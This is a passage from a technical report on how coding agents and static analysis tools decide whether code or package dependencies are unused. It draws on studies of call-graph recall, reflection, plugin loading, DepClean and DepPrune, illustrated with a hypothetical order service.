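If the probability of "unused" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the method deletes line 4, that line scores 0.7 and is probably responsible for the prediction. Deleting a condition such as an "if" would change which code runs, so the method hides the condition instead. It keeps the lines whose scores are close to the highest.

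In the third stage, a larger model receives the program and the suspect lines. It decides whether the code is dead, explains why and writes a corrected version. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it further on 1,500 examples. GPT-4o, given the correct labels, helped write the explanations and corrections in these examples.

The full dataset has 19,639 Python and Java samples, of which 12,628 are normal, 4,495 contain unused code and 2,516 contain unreachable code. Chen and colleagues set aside about a tenth for the final test. They scored each system by F1, which combines precision P (the share of its reports that match the labels) and recall R (the share of labelled cases it finds) as 2PR/(P + R).

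| System | F1 for unused code (%) | F1 for unreachable code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DCE-LLM | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| CodeBERT filter alone | 93.5 | 96.6 |
| DCE-LLM without the line scores | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| DCE-LLM without the extra training of Qwen2 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o with three worked examples | 34.9 | 45.0 |

GPT-4o found 47% of the cases labelled unused, and 36% of the cases it reported as unused had that label. The CodeBERT filter alone did nearly as well as the complete system, so the high scores come mostly from this small classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled samples. The larger model mainly adds explanations and corrections.

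The labels for unused code come from Vulture for Python and from IntelliJ IDEA, a programming environment, for Java. Chen and colleagues assume that both are always right, so an F1 of 94% measures agreement with these tools, even where they wrongly report live code as unused. If the test included Vulture's greet script, a model would gain credit for repeating Vulture's mistake and lose credit for recognising that the method is live. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors may be correct, but the study doesn't check how many.

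The labels for unreachable code are more reliable because Chen and colleagues inserted that code themselves, behind conditions that can never be true. They used 62 patterns and kept 30 of them out of training. One pattern tests whether the first item of a sorted list is larger than the last. IntelliJ IDEA recognised only 18 of the 62, so the trained models added something here. But the patterns are contrived, and code that a team has abandoned over the years seldom resembles them.

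All the samples come from online judges, websites where programmers submit short solutions to set problems. These programs are self-contained, so Vulture probably makes fewer mistakes on them than it would on the order service. It also means the test contains nothing like the order service's six items, which are used by something outside the visible code. The CodeBERT filter accepts only 512 tokens, or word fragments, which is a few dozen lines of code. GPT-4o and Qwen2 are now several generations old, so the comparison between them is of historical interest.

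### Later evaluations on whole repositories

The cleanup benchmark by Yuan and colleagues used much newer models and complete Python projects. On average, a task required removing 257 lines across about 16 files. GPT-6 Astra deleted 76% of the lines it should have deleted but resolved a much smaller share of the tasks, because a task counted as resolved only if every test file passed. The seven models failed to resolve their task in 1,201 runs. The agent deleted nothing in only 2% of these runs, and removed at least nine-tenths of the obsolete lines in 12%. When GPT-6 Astra failed, it had nearly always submitted its work as finished instead of running out of time. It could not see the final tests, just as an agent in a real project can't see every later use of the code.

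The 76% measures recall and has no matching figure for precision, so it can't be compared with DCE-LLM's F1. About 8% of runs broke a working test, but this understates the error rate because in 87 of the 200 tasks, every test file was failing at the start, so no deletion could cause a new failure. Among the 791 runs in which the tests could have revealed damage, about 15% broke a working test.

Telling the agents which files contained obsolete code raised the share of lines they correctly deleted by 15 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but lowered it by 3 for Qwen3.8-27B. Finding the right files is therefore only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra tended to resolve fewer tasks when the obsolete code was spread over more files, where each deletion depends on callers elsewhere in the code.

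*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* tested whether agents could identify unneeded code that they had just written themselves. When the agents audited their own patches, they found 36% of the unneeded code, and 66% of the code they marked for removal was unneeded. An automatic procedure that used tests to decide what to remove found 67% of the unneeded code, but only 46% of what it removed was unneeded. Most of its mistakes involved behaviour that no test exercised. New code in a small patch differs from old code in a large project, but in both cases a model has to judge whether anything needs the code.

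Some code runs regularly but has no value, such as code that writes log messages no developer reads any more. Reachability analysis can't identify it as unused because the program still runs it. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agents' removals of logging code with developers' removals in the same projects. Between 95.6% and 100% of the agents' results were valid code, but the agents often removed different log messages than the developers had or changed unrelated code. Removing different messages isn't necessarily wrong, since two developers might also disagree about which to keep.

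## References that are made only while the program runs

The order service calls the export function (a) through a dynamic reference, which the program resolves only at run time. Dynamic references let developers add a web page or a payment method without changing the code that calls it, but the new function then has no visible caller. Most of the following examples are in Python, and all could come from the order service.

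### Names that the program looks up

Reflection is a program's ability to inspect and use its own parts by name. In this example, the word "cancel" arrives with a customer's request, and the program calls cancel_order:

```python
action = request.args["action"]        # "cancel"
getattr(order, action + "_order")()
```

The full name cancel_order occurs only where the method is defined. A search for "_order" would find the second line, but the agent would have to think of searching for part of the name.

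A program can also compute the name of a file to import. This code loads the tax rules for whichever country is in the settings:

```python
country = settings["country"]          # "de"
rules = importlib.import_module("tax_rules." + country)
```

No file imports tax_rules/de.py by name, so a tool that follows imports would report it as unused. If the folder also contains fr.py and it.py, and no file imports those by name either, it is more likely that a shared loader imports all three at run time than that all three were abandoned.

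The export function depends on a lookup table keyed by strings:

```python
ROUTES = {"/orders/export": "export_orders"}

def handle(path):
    return getattr(views, ROUTES[path])()
```

When a browser requests /orders/export, handle reads the string from the table, finds the function of that name in the module views, and calls it. The agent should keep the function because it is reachable from a web route. If the agent deleted it, the service would still start, because Python looks up the name only when a request arrives, but the first person to request the spreadsheet would get an error. If the table held the function itself instead of its name in quotation marks, the deletion would make the service fail visibly at startup. The code doesn't show whether anyone still requests the spreadsheet.

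### Callers outside the project's code

With dependency injection, a framework creates the objects that a class needs and passes them in. This example uses Spring, a Java framework:

```java
@Component
class MailNotifier implements Notifier { ... }

@Component
class Checkout {
    Checkout(Notifier notifier) { ... }
}
```

Spring finds both classes by the label @Component, creates a MailNotifier and gives it to Checkout. No other code needs to mention MailNotifier. A call graph may show Checkout calling a method of Notifier, but an analysis that considers only classes the code explicitly instantiates will not connect that call to MailNotifier.

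Plugin registration often moves the reference into a configuration file. This entry in a Python project's description registers a payment method:

```toml
[project.entry-points."shop.payments"]
invoice = "shop.invoice:InvoicePayment"
```

At startup, the program loads everything registered under shop.payments. Log4j, a logging library for Java, searches a plugin class for the first static method with a particular label and calls it, so the method's name needn't appear even in a configuration file.

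Some frameworks rely on the name alone. Django, a Python web framework, calls the following method because its name consists of "clean_" and the name of a field in the form:

```python
class AddressForm(forms.Form):
    postcode = forms.CharField()

    def clean_postcode(self): ...
```

Templates, the files from which a program builds web pages or emails, can also call code. Django runs the method total_with_tax when it fills in this line of HTML:

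```html
<p>Total: {{ order.total_with_tax }}</p>
```

### Stored objects and imports with side effects

Serialisation turns an object into data that a program can store and later rebuild. Python's pickle format stores the name of the object's class along with its contents:

```python
job = pickle.loads(row.data)           # the data names the class RefundJob
job.run()
```

Suppose an earlier version of the service saved refund jobs in a database, and the current version no longer creates any. The RefundJob class then looks abandoned, but the service still needs it to process any jobs left in the database.

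Importing a file also runs the code at its top level. The first line below imports a file whose contents follow it:

```python
import shop.receipts                   # no later line uses this name

# in shop/receipts.py:
@on("order_paid")
def send_receipt(order): ...
```

A program might use a line beginning with @on to register send_receipt as the function to call after each payment. That line runs only when another file imports the module containing it. A linter may report the import as unused because no later line refers to it. If an agent deletes the import, send_receipt is never registered, and the program stops sending receipts to customers without reporting an error.

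| Mechanism | Search for the item's name | Call graph | What would reveal the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Only the definition | A lookup with no known target | The values that can arrive in the request |
| Computed import | No import of the file | An import with no known target | The loader and the country settings in use |
| String table | The string in the table | No edge to the function | The code that reads the table, or a list of active routes |
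| Dependency injection | The labelled class | A call to Notifier, possibly without MailNotifier | The framework's list of objects it has created |
| Plugin registration | The configuration entry, if the search covers that file | Usually nothing, since the entry isn't code | A list of plugins loaded at startup |
| Naming convention | Only the definition | No edge, unless the tool has rules for the framework | The framework's documentation, or a submitted form |
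| Template | The template, if the search covers HTML | No edge from the page | Rendering the page |
| Serialisation | Only the definition, once no code creates the object | No edge to the class | The class names in the stored data |
| Import with side effects | The definition of send_receipt | The registration, but no call to send_receipt | The registered functions with and without the import |

### Why analysis tools accept these gaps

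A tool could avoid missing any of these uses by drawing an edge to every possible target whenever it couldn't determine the actual target of a call. Suppose main, in the earlier example with eight functions, calls a function whose name comes from a web request. The tool would have to treat all eight as possible targets, so it would mark old_discount and round_price as live and report no dead code.

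Runtime references are easier to analyse when the source code limits what they can refer to. If the program always puts "export_" in front of the requested name, only functions whose names begin that way are candidates. The client library for HBase, a database, reads a class name from configuration, but the class must be a kind of Filter. An analyser can therefore assume that the relevant method of any Filter class might be called, without assuming the same about the rest of the program. It will keep some unused filters, but it can still find dead code elsewhere.

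When the source code doesn't limit what a runtime reference could name, makers of analysis tools usually don't assume that it could name anything. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't deliberately leave something out (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015). They coined the word "soundy" for an analysis that covers all possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately leaves out some behaviour of a few difficult ones. For example, a soundy tool may treat JavaScript's eval, which runs a string as code, as if it did nothing, unless the tool can work out the string in advance.

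The manifesto makes this choice because covering every possible behaviour fills the results with calls that never happen, and the number of those calls can make the analysis too slow to finish. In lecture slides about Java's Class.forName, which finds a class by its name, Smaragdakis also argues that returning every class in the program would be too imprecise. He suggests measuring how much an analysis misses and bringing that amount close to zero.

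Livshits and colleagues also argue that many people who use code editors, bug finders and even automated refactoring tools can tolerate omissions. That argument is weaker for deletion. If a call graph is missing an edge, an editor that uses it may fail to suggest a function name, but an agent that relies on it may delete the function. Livshits and colleagues warn that an analysis that ignored reflection would probably omit most of the code in a large program such as the Eclipse programming environment.

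The manifesto recommends that researchers state which features their analyses ignore. A cleanup agent could use that information to search the project for those features, such as eval, getattr, import_module and similar functions, before it trusts a list of dead code. If a tool ignores eval and the project never uses eval, that gap does no harm. But a framework's own lookups are in an installed package, so a search limited to the project won't find them.

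### How many live methods call graphs miss

Reflection is common enough that an agent can't treat it as a rare case. *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection* (Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju, 2017) surveys methods for analysing reflection and counts difficult patterns in 461 open-source Java projects. It concludes that an analysis can't ignore reflection in 78% of the projects. Common difficulties included code that lists the methods of a class and selects some of them by a rule, and dynamic proxies, which are objects that Java generates at run time to stand in for others. The 78% figure doesn't measure how many functions in the affected projects would look dead.

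To estimate the latter, researchers run a program, record the methods that execute, and check whether a static call graph contains them. If D is the set of methods that ran and S the set in the static graph, then

recall = |S ∩ D| / |D|.

A dead-code tool that reported every method outside the graph would wrongly report a share 1 − recall of the methods that ran.

*On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, 2020) compared the static call graphs of 31 Java programs with the methods that ran under the projects' own tests and under automatically generated tests. The median recall was 0.884, so a typical graph lacked nearly 12% of the methods that ran. Recall was lower for the projects' own tests (0.859) than for the generated ones (0.904), probably because developers' tests exercise more of the dynamic features. Only about a fifth of the missed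 methods belonged to the applications and their third-party libraries. The rest were part of Java's own library, which an agent cleaning up a project would not delete.

Support for dynamic features raised the median to 0.935, but the analysis then finished within six hours for only 20 of the 31 programs. Methods were missed mainly because the program had obtained an object through native code (code outside Java that the analyser doesn't read) or because the Java virtual machine, which runs the program, had called a method itself. Reflective calls are a more obvious cause but were responsible less often, so searching for them would not find every place where the graph is incomplete.

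In *Total Recall?*, Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024) object to using tests for this measurement. Tests may start in places where the real program never starts, so they can make a good graph look incomplete or a poor one look accurate. Helm and colleagues instead ran four Java programs from realistic entry points. They collected input files, added others by hand to reach code that hadn't run, and used a fuzzer, which keeps altering inputs, to reach more.

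Even these runs don't cover everything a program can do. Let r be the measured recall, and c the share of all possible calls from the chosen entry point that the runs covered. Helm and colleagues show that the true recall lies between

rc and 1 − (1 − r)c.

The lower limit applies if the graph misses every call that didn't occur in the runs, and the upper limit if it contains all of those calls. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the true recall could be from 0.45 to 0.95. Nobody can measure c directly, but adding inputs that reach new calls narrows the range.

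The study compared eight implementations of three techniques. Class-hierarchy analysis assumes a call can target any class of a suitable type. Rapid type analysis includes only classes that the program appears to create objects from, and control-flow analysis also tracks which objects can reach each call. The table gives results for Batik, a graphics toolkit, including the Java library code it uses. Precision is the share of methods in the call graph that ran. It is a minimum because more inputs could cause more of those methods to run.

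| Method and tool | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy, OPAL | 97.6 | 7.3 |
| Rapid type, WALA | 92.8 | 10.5 |
| Rapid type, OPAL | 63.4 | 40.1 |
| Control flow, Doop | 65.4 | 48.8 |
| Control flow, OPAL | 62.3 | 44.6 |

A dead-code tool using OPAL's class-hierarchy graph would have wrongly reported as unused 2.4% of the methods that ran, compared with 37.7% using OPAL's control-flow graph. The class-hierarchy graph is safer, but it also contains many more methods that may never run, so the tool would find less dead code. The name of an analysis is a poor guide to how many executed methods it finds, since WALA's rapid type analysis found far more than OPAL's. Results also depend on the program, and on Jasml, a small Java tool, seven of the eight implementations found every method that ran.

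A single dynamic reference can also hide an entire library from analysis. To use Xerces, which reads XML files, the test program puts the name of a Xerces class in a system property (a named setting), and Java then creates an object of that class by reflection. None of the control-flow analyses could follow this step, so their graphs contained no methods from the core of Xerces. An agent would probably question a report that the whole library was dead, but it is less likely to question one that wrongly lists a single export function as dead for the same reason.

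Android apps are particularly difficult because the Android framework calls much of their code. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* gives the example of an app that calls execute on a background task. Android then runs the task's doInBackground method, which the app itself never calls. The study ran 13 analysis tools on 1,000 apps and compared their call graphs with the methods that ran during five minutes of random input. On average, the tools missed 61% of those methods, and the more precise graphs tended to miss more. The tools' main purposes include finding data leaks and malware, so the figure isn't an error rate for dead-code detectors, but a detector that used the same graphs would miss the same methods.

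Good results on short examples don't reliably carry over to real programs. Helm and colleagues cite PyCG, a call-graph tool for Python, which passed 103 of 112 small tests but found only 70% of the calls in five real applications. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) examined Java tools and found that just 2.9% of the calls they missed in real programs matched a cause identified in small test programs. Most of the others arose from interactions between an application, its libraries and its frameworks.

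### Whether a language model can do better

A language model may have learned in training that Django calls clean_postcode and that Spring creates classes labelled @Component, so it doesn't need the written rules that a static analyser depends on. This should help most when the convention is widely documented and both halves of the reference are in the model's context. For clean_postcode, the field and the method are in the same class.

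A model that recognises Django's `clean_<fieldname>` convention still has to check that the form has a field of that name. If a developer has removed the field `postcode` but left `clean_postcode` behind, Django no longer calls the method through this convention, and a model that looks only for the `clean_` prefix would keep dead code. A company's own framework is harder because the model probably hasn't seen it in training, so it must find and read the code that does the lookup.

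The convention isn't enough to identify the code in use when the name is absent from the repository. A model can infer that the service loads tax rules by country, but if each server has its own country setting, it can't determine which rules are in use. It can only keep them all or ask someone. The refund job is harder to trace because the code that loads it mentions neither the class nor a folder where it might be. A better model would have no more information about the database's contents.

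The study by Rafieian and colleagues gives some evidence of what a model can do. They recorded calls that happened at run time but were missing from the call graphs of OPAL, WALA and Soot, another Java analyser. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, was then asked to explain why the analyser had missed each call. The system accepted an explanation only if added code detected the suspected pattern as the program ran, a small test program reproduced the missed call, and a warning inserted into the analyser appeared at the suspected place.

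Of 1,459 missed calls, the agent explained 151 individually, and the system matched another 1,227 to those explanations. The agent could not explain the remaining 81, so it succeeded on about 65% of the calls it analysed individually. A manual audit confirmed all 151 explanations, but 29 of them had needed a new report after a check failed. In one case, the agent first blamed reflection for a call that WALA had missed. After the check did not confirm this, the agent found that WALA had lost track of an object when the program stored it in a map, a table of keys and values.

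These results show that a model can often explain a dynamic reference when it is given the calling and called functions and can run code to test its explanation. An agent deciding whether to delete the export function has a harder task, because it must first find out whether any such call exists. The study doesn't measure how often a model would find one from the source code alone. The full procedure takes an average of 30 minutes per call, so it would also be slow for a long list of candidates.

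The warnings may be more useful for cleanup. Rafieian and colleagues left them in the analysers and ran the analysers on eight new programs. The warnings flagged between 75% and 83% of the causes of missed calls, depending on the tool. An agent could use them to decide which reports of dead code need a closer look. The study gives no false-alarm rate, because a warning may be correct even if no missed call was observed.

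Another option is to make the reference explicit in the source code before deciding what to delete. In the same study, a coding agent tried to remove 47 patterns that had caused the analyser to miss calls. In 30 cases, the rewritten program passed its tests and the analyser no longer missed the call. One change replaced a request for all values of a type with a written list of those values, which developers must update whenever they add a value. The other 17 cases involved functions that the agent couldn't safely replace or behaviour that no analysis can determine from the source.

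The running program is a better place to look for names that aren't in the source. *Heaps Don't Lie* (2019) proposes giving an analyser a snapshot of the program's memory. In its example, a program holds the names of many classes but has used only three of them by reflection. The snapshot contains all the names, including those that a recording of reflective calls would miss. A snapshot of the order service could likewise include every route and loaded plugin, even those nobody has used that day, but it would not include a refund job still in the database.

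## Removing packages that no code appears to import

A project can also use an entire package only through a dynamic reference, as with the database driver (b) that the order service declares but never imports. Removing a package often means deleting one line, but that line may bring in hundreds of other packages. An agent therefore has to check both whether any code uses a package and how the package came to be installed.

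### Manifests, lockfiles and dependency trees

A project declares its direct dependencies in a manifest, such as package.json for JavaScript, requirements.txt for Python, or pom.xml for Java projects built with Maven. A package manager downloads these and their transitive dependencies, which together form a dependency tree with the project at its root. Because a manifest may allow a range of versions, many package managers also write a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the tree. Java projects with several modules can put shared dependencies in a parent pom.xml, and each module then inherits all of them, including those it doesn't need.

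An agent can remove a direct dependency by deleting its line from the manifest, but a transitive dependency has no such line. In Maven, the agent can add an exclusion, which makes Maven leave out a package that another package depends on. With npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, the agent can delete the package from the lockfile, but npm may add the package back when it next regenerates that file.

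Deleting a declaration can also change which version of a package a project gets, even if the package stays installed. When parts of the dependency tree require different versions, Maven uses the one declared closest to the root. *A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (Soto-Valero, Harrand and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of jxls-poi, part of a Java library for Excel reports. Its parent pom.xml declares version 1.7.12 of a logging package, while one of its dependencies requires version 1.7.26. Maven uses the older version because its declaration is closer to the root.

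### Uses that leave no import

In the order service, the name of the driver is part of the database's address:

```python
engine = create_engine(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])

# value on the production server:
# postgresql+psycopg2://orders@db.internal/shop
```

The function create_engine belongs to SQLAlchemy, a Python database library. It reads the beginning of the database address, finds the name psycopg2 and imports that driver. No source file contains the name, because the address is a setting on the server. If the agent removes psycopg2 from the manifest, the next fresh installation of the service will fail when it calls create_engine, either at start-up or when the first order arrives. The tests may still pass if they use SQLite, a small database whose driver comes with Python. The agent should keep psycopg2 because the call to create_engine shows that the service needs a database driver,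 even though it doesn't show which one production uses.

Several other kinds of package can be in use without an import. A script in the manifest usually runs a build tool such as webpack, which combines JavaScript files for the browser. A linter loads the plugins named in its configuration file. When a TypeScript file imports the web framework express, the compiler looks for @types/express, a companion package that describes the framework's functions. A peer dependency is a package that another package needs the project to supply, as a library of React components needs React. A developer may also list a transitive dependency in the manifest just to force a version without a known security flaw.

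| Package | Where to find the use | What happens after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Database driver (b) | The connection address | The program fails at start-up or on first use |
| Command-line build tool | Scripts in the manifest or on the build server | The next build fails |
| Plugin | The configuration file of the tool that loads it | The tool fails when it next starts |
| Type definitions | The import of the package they describe | The build may fail its type check, but types play no part at run time |
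| Peer dependency | The manifest of the package that expects it | Installation fails or brings in another version, or the program fails when it loads the other package |
| Security pin | A comment or the project's history, if anyone recorded the reason | Nothing fails, but the vulnerable version may return |

The security pin is the hardest of these to protect with tests, because the program works with either version. Deleting a package's line by hand can also cause a failure, because npm ci, which installs exactly what the lockfile lists, stops if the manifest and lockfile disagree. The agent should let npm update both files instead.

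A project may also rely on a package that it never declared. The Java package streams-filters imports Google's Guava library without listing it in its pom.xml. It gets Guava through streams-core, a declared dependency that depends on streams-utils, which depends on Guava. An agent that removed streams-core would also remove Guava, and the project would no longer compile.

### How tools judge packages

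The simplest tools compare the manifest with the source code. In JavaScript, depcheck reports any declared package for which it finds no import statement. *Detecting and removing bloated dependencies in CommonJS packages* (Liu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) explains why this method is unreliable for CommonJS, the older of JavaScript's two main systems for loading files. CommonJS loads a package by calling an ordinary function, require, so a program can compute the package's name or call require only under certain conditions.

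DepClean, the tool that Soto-Valero and colleagues built for Java, reads bytecode, the compiled form of a program. It also checks whether the project needs each transitive dependency. Suppose a path in the tree leads from the project through packages d₁, d₂ and so on to dₙ. Let U₀ be the project's own code, and let Uᵢ be the parts of package dᵢ that Uᵢ₋₁ refers to. DepClean reports dₙ as bloated if

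Uᵢ = ∅ for some i from 1 to n.

For example, a client library from the Eclipse Milo project uses part of the package bsd-parser-core, which depends on gson. The part the client uses never calls gson, so U₂ is empty and DepClean reports gson as bloated. A tool that only checked whether bsd-parser-core uses gson would keep it. But if DepClean misses the reference from the project to d₁, every later set on that path is empty, and a branch of packages that are in use can look unused.

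DepClean recognises a class name that the code contains as a string, but not one supplied in a connection address. It also misses uses that disappear during compilation. Lombok, a Java library, generates routine methods while the project compiles and leaves no reference to itself in the bytecode. DepClean reports it as bloated, although the source code imports it and won't compile without it. In this case, searching the source code for the import works better than analysing the bytecode.

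Liu and colleagues took a different approach with DepPrune, which observes the program as it runs:

1. Install the project's packages and list those that the lockfile marks as necessary at run time.
2. Run the project's tests while strace, a Linux utility, records every file that the program opens.
3. Match the opened JavaScript and data files to packages by the folders they are in.
4. Remove every package with no opened file, reinstall the project and run the same tests again. If something breaks, restore the packages responsible.

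Under this rule, opening one file counts as a use even if the program never calls a function in it. This matters because a file can do necessary work as soon as the program loads it. Liu and colleagues compared DepPrune on 77 of the projects with Stubbifier, which uses records of which functions ran. Stubbifier flagged 35,162 installed packages, but removing 15,228 of them (43%) made tests fail. In a sample of 100 such errors, 77 involved code outside any function.

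### What the Java studies found

In 9,639 Java libraries on Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, DepClean classified 75.1% of 723,444 dependency relations as bloated. A relation is one project's dependency on one package, so the same package can be bloated in one project and necessary in another.

| Kind of dependency | Relations | Bloated | Share bloated |
|---|---|---|---|
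| Direct | 44,488 | 19,673 | 44.2% |
| Inherited | 180,693 | 111,649 | 61.8% |
| Transitive | 498,263 | 412,288 | 82.7% |
| All | 723,444 | 543,610 | 75.1% |

An agent that only deletes lines from a project's own manifest can directly remove only the 19,673 bloated direct dependencies, less than 4% of the bloated total. The median library had no bloated direct dependencies, while one library declared 147 packages, of which DepClean reported 133 as bloated.

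"Bloated" in this table means that DepClean found no chain of references to the package. The researchers define the term more broadly, as unnecessary for building or running the project, but they didn't test that for the 543,610 dependencies by removing them. They tested removals only in a second study, of 30 well-known open-source projects, where they removed a direct dependency, rebuilt the project and ran its tests. If the build failed, they assumed that the project used the package dynamically and kept it. If everything passed, they proposed the removal to the project's developers.

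Developers merged 18 of the 21 pull requests they answered, removing 131 packages from their projects' dependency trees. They accepted 14 of 15 requests to remove direct dependencies but only 4 of 8 to exclude transitive ones. (The two groups total 23 because one request appears in both and another is listed twice in the second.) Failed builds had already caught some of DepClean's mistakes, so the merge rate measures how developers received checked proposals, not how accurate the tool was.

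The one rejected removal of a direct dependency was a false positive that had passed the check. DepClean reported junit-jupiter-engine as unused in Checkstyle, a tool that checks Java code. Checkstyle's developers had added the package to run integration tests, and the test system loads it by reflection. The build passed without it, perhaps because the integration tests didn't run. The developers asked for a way to list packages known to be used dynamically, and the researchers added one to DepClean. A coding agent could also use such a list to avoid removing those packages.

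A merged pull request doesn't prove that a package was unnecessary either. The developers of Undertow, a web server, agreed to remove six packages from its benchmarks, including jmh-generator-annprocess, which generates benchmark code during compilation. Like Lombok, it may therefore leave no reference in the bytecode. The study reports that the removal made the compiled file smaller, but not whether the benchmarks still ran.

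Developers objected to exclusions mainly because someone has to maintain them. A developer of the database Accumulo pointed out that what a project's dependencies need changes over time, and that the project's developers can't always know which transitive packages they require. If an agent excludes a package and a later version of its parent starts to use it, the program may fail long after the cleanup. Developers of the automation server Jenkins kept a package that its own code didn't use because a plugin in another repository relied on it.

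In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies*, Soto-Valero, Durieux and Baudry (2021) tested whether packages that look unused, which they call bloated, later come into use. They ran DepClean on 31,515 versions of the dependency trees of 435 Java projects. Of the direct dependencies that were ever bloated, 89.2% stayed bloated from then on, as did 93.3% of the transitive ones. They conclude that developers can remove bloated dependencies with confidence.

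The data support a narrower conclusion, because DepClean classified the dependencies in every version. If it wrongly reported Lombok as bloated in one version, it would probably do so in the next, and the repeated mistake would count as stability. The study also lists h2, a database written in Java, as bloated in every examined version of a project called norm from 2018 to 2020. It doesn't report whether norm loaded h2 through a connection address, but if it did, h2 would still appear as bloated in every version.

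The remaining 10.8% of direct dependencies either came into use after DepClean had reported them as bloated or switched back and forth between used and bloated. One project declared a package called json for over a year before DepClean found any use of it, and then used it in every later version. An agent that removed it during that first year would have deleted a package the developers later used.

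The project's history can help an agent tell these cases apart. Apache Ignite, a data-processing system, once used a logging package widely and then replaced it with its own logger, but its connector to the coordination service ZooKeeper still declared the old package. An agent that finds such a replacement has a good reason to remove the old package. But in 84.3% of the cases in which a direct dependency became bloated, it was bloated from the time someone added it, so there was no earlier use to find. Some of these packages were mistakes or leftovers from copied manifests. Others may have been in use all along in a way that DepClean can't detect, so if the project never imported a package, the missing import is weak evidence that the package is unused.

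A package that the code doesn't use may still be unsafe to remove. When Apache Commons DBCP, a library for database connections, updated a package called geronimo-transaction, the new version had moved all the classes DBCP used into one of its own dependencies. DepClean correctly found that DBCP no longer used geronimo-transaction itself. Removing its declaration could still have broken the build, because that declaration brought in the package that now contained the classes. The safe edit would be to declare that package before removing geronimo-transaction.

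### What the JavaScript study found

DepPrune removed 25,566 of the 50,488 dependencies installed across 91 CommonJS projects (50.6%), and all 10,268 test cases still passed. It removed 120 of the 869 direct dependencies (13.8%) and 51.3% of the indirect ones. If npm had installed several copies of a package, each copy was counted separately.

Deleting the 120 direct dependencies from the manifests removed another 4,167 packages. In podcast-search, an unnecessary declaration of npm itself accounted for 680 of the 681 installed packages. But most bloated packages are harder to remove. About 83% of the indirect ones came from direct dependencies that the projects needed, so leaving them out required editing the lockfile. The researchers recommend running DepPrune before each release, since npm can bring those packages back.

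The passing tests are weaker evidence than the 100% figure suggests, because Liu and colleagues used the same tests to identify packages that looked unused and to check the removals. Removing a package that the program never opened during the first run is unlikely to cause a failure in the second. The result therefore mainly shows that the projects can pass their tests without these packages. To make the tests more informative, the researchers chose projects whose tests ran at least 70% of the code, with a median of 96.9%. An agent would have less reason to trust the same result on a less well-tested project.

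Liu and colleagues also examined the 120 direct dependencies by hand. Fifty were development tools, such as webpack, that had been listed as runtime dependencies. Users of the finished project don't need them, but its developers may need them for the next build. An agent should usually move such a package to the manifest's list of development dependencies, because the misclassification itself is harmless but deleting the package could break the build. DepPrune may also have misjudged 20 of the 120 because they belong to command-line tasks that the tests don't run.

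Tests can also pass because a different version of the removed package takes its place. The project eslint-plugin-ocd had two versions of the package resolve-from because one of its dependencies required an older version. When the researchers removed the older one, the JavaScript engine found the newer version in a higher folder and the tests passed. They found 1,615 such packages, which were opened during a project's tests but could be removed without making the tests fail. DepPrune kept them all, since a later update might expose the incompatibility.

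Depcheck, which searches for imports, did much worse. It reported 162 direct dependencies as unused, and removing 78 of them made tests fail. The projects loaded 40 of those 78 under names computed at run time, 10 of them in one project, screwdriver. The other 38 were testing tools, which developers need but the finished program doesn't.

Combining the two methods would not protect the order service's driver, psycopg2, if the tests ran on SQLite. A search for imports would not find it, and neither would a record of the files opened during the tests. The agent therefore needs other evidence. It can search scripts, configuration files and deployment files for the package's name and for any commands the package provides. It can also use the package manager to list the other packages that require it. For a driver, it can start the service with a database address of the same form as the one in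 production.

### Dependency changes by agents

Agents remove packages regularly, but existing counts don't show how often the removals are wrong. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to manifests in the AIDev subset of popular repositories. Agents made 53,277 of these changes, of which 45% were additions, 29.5% (about 15,700) were removals and 25.5% were version updates. The study's totals imply that removals made up about 37% of people's changes, but people and agents weren't necessarily doing the same kinds of work.

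The study doesn't separate removals of unused packages from other removals. A developer who replaces one package with another makes one addition and one removal, and neither shows that a package was unused. The researchers also didn't check whether any code used the removed packages or whether the projects still worked without them.

The study also found that agents' additions and updates introduced 924 versions with known vulnerabilities, while their removals and updates fixed 826. By this measure, removing psycopg2 from the order service would count as an improvement if the installed version had a known vulnerability, even though the service could no longer reach its database. Removing a security pin would not count as harm, because the study checks for vulnerabilities only in versions that a manifest change adds or updates.

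Singla and colleagues used these findings to design DepDec-Bench, a proposed benchmark for agents' decisions about dependencies. Its four groups of tasks test whether an agent reuses a package that the project already has, adds a suitable one when necessary, avoids adding one without need, and chooses a safe version. None of the tasks involves deciding whether to remove a package. However, the benchmark gives credit for reusing a package only if a record of the run shows that the program loaded it, and this technique would also suit a removal task.

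*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) has no figures on removals because it covers only the lines that each pull request added. Of 26,760 agent pull requests in four groups of languages, 29.5% added at least one library import, but only 1.3% added a dependency to a manifest.

The two studies draw on the same collection of pull requests but differ widely on how often agents added dependencies. Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions, while Twist and Zhang count 2,128. Twist and Zhang cover fewer languages and about four-fifths as many agent pull requests, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. The counts probably depend heavily on how each study extracts changes from manifests, so the figure of 15,700 removals is uncertain too.

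## Removing feature flags and the code behind them

The order service finds its database driver through an address on a server, and it gets its feature flag values in a similar way. The repository contains both branches of the code, but a value from outside the repository determines which one runs. An agent that removes a flag must therefore find out which branch to keep, and the source code may not contain that information.

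### From rollout to removal

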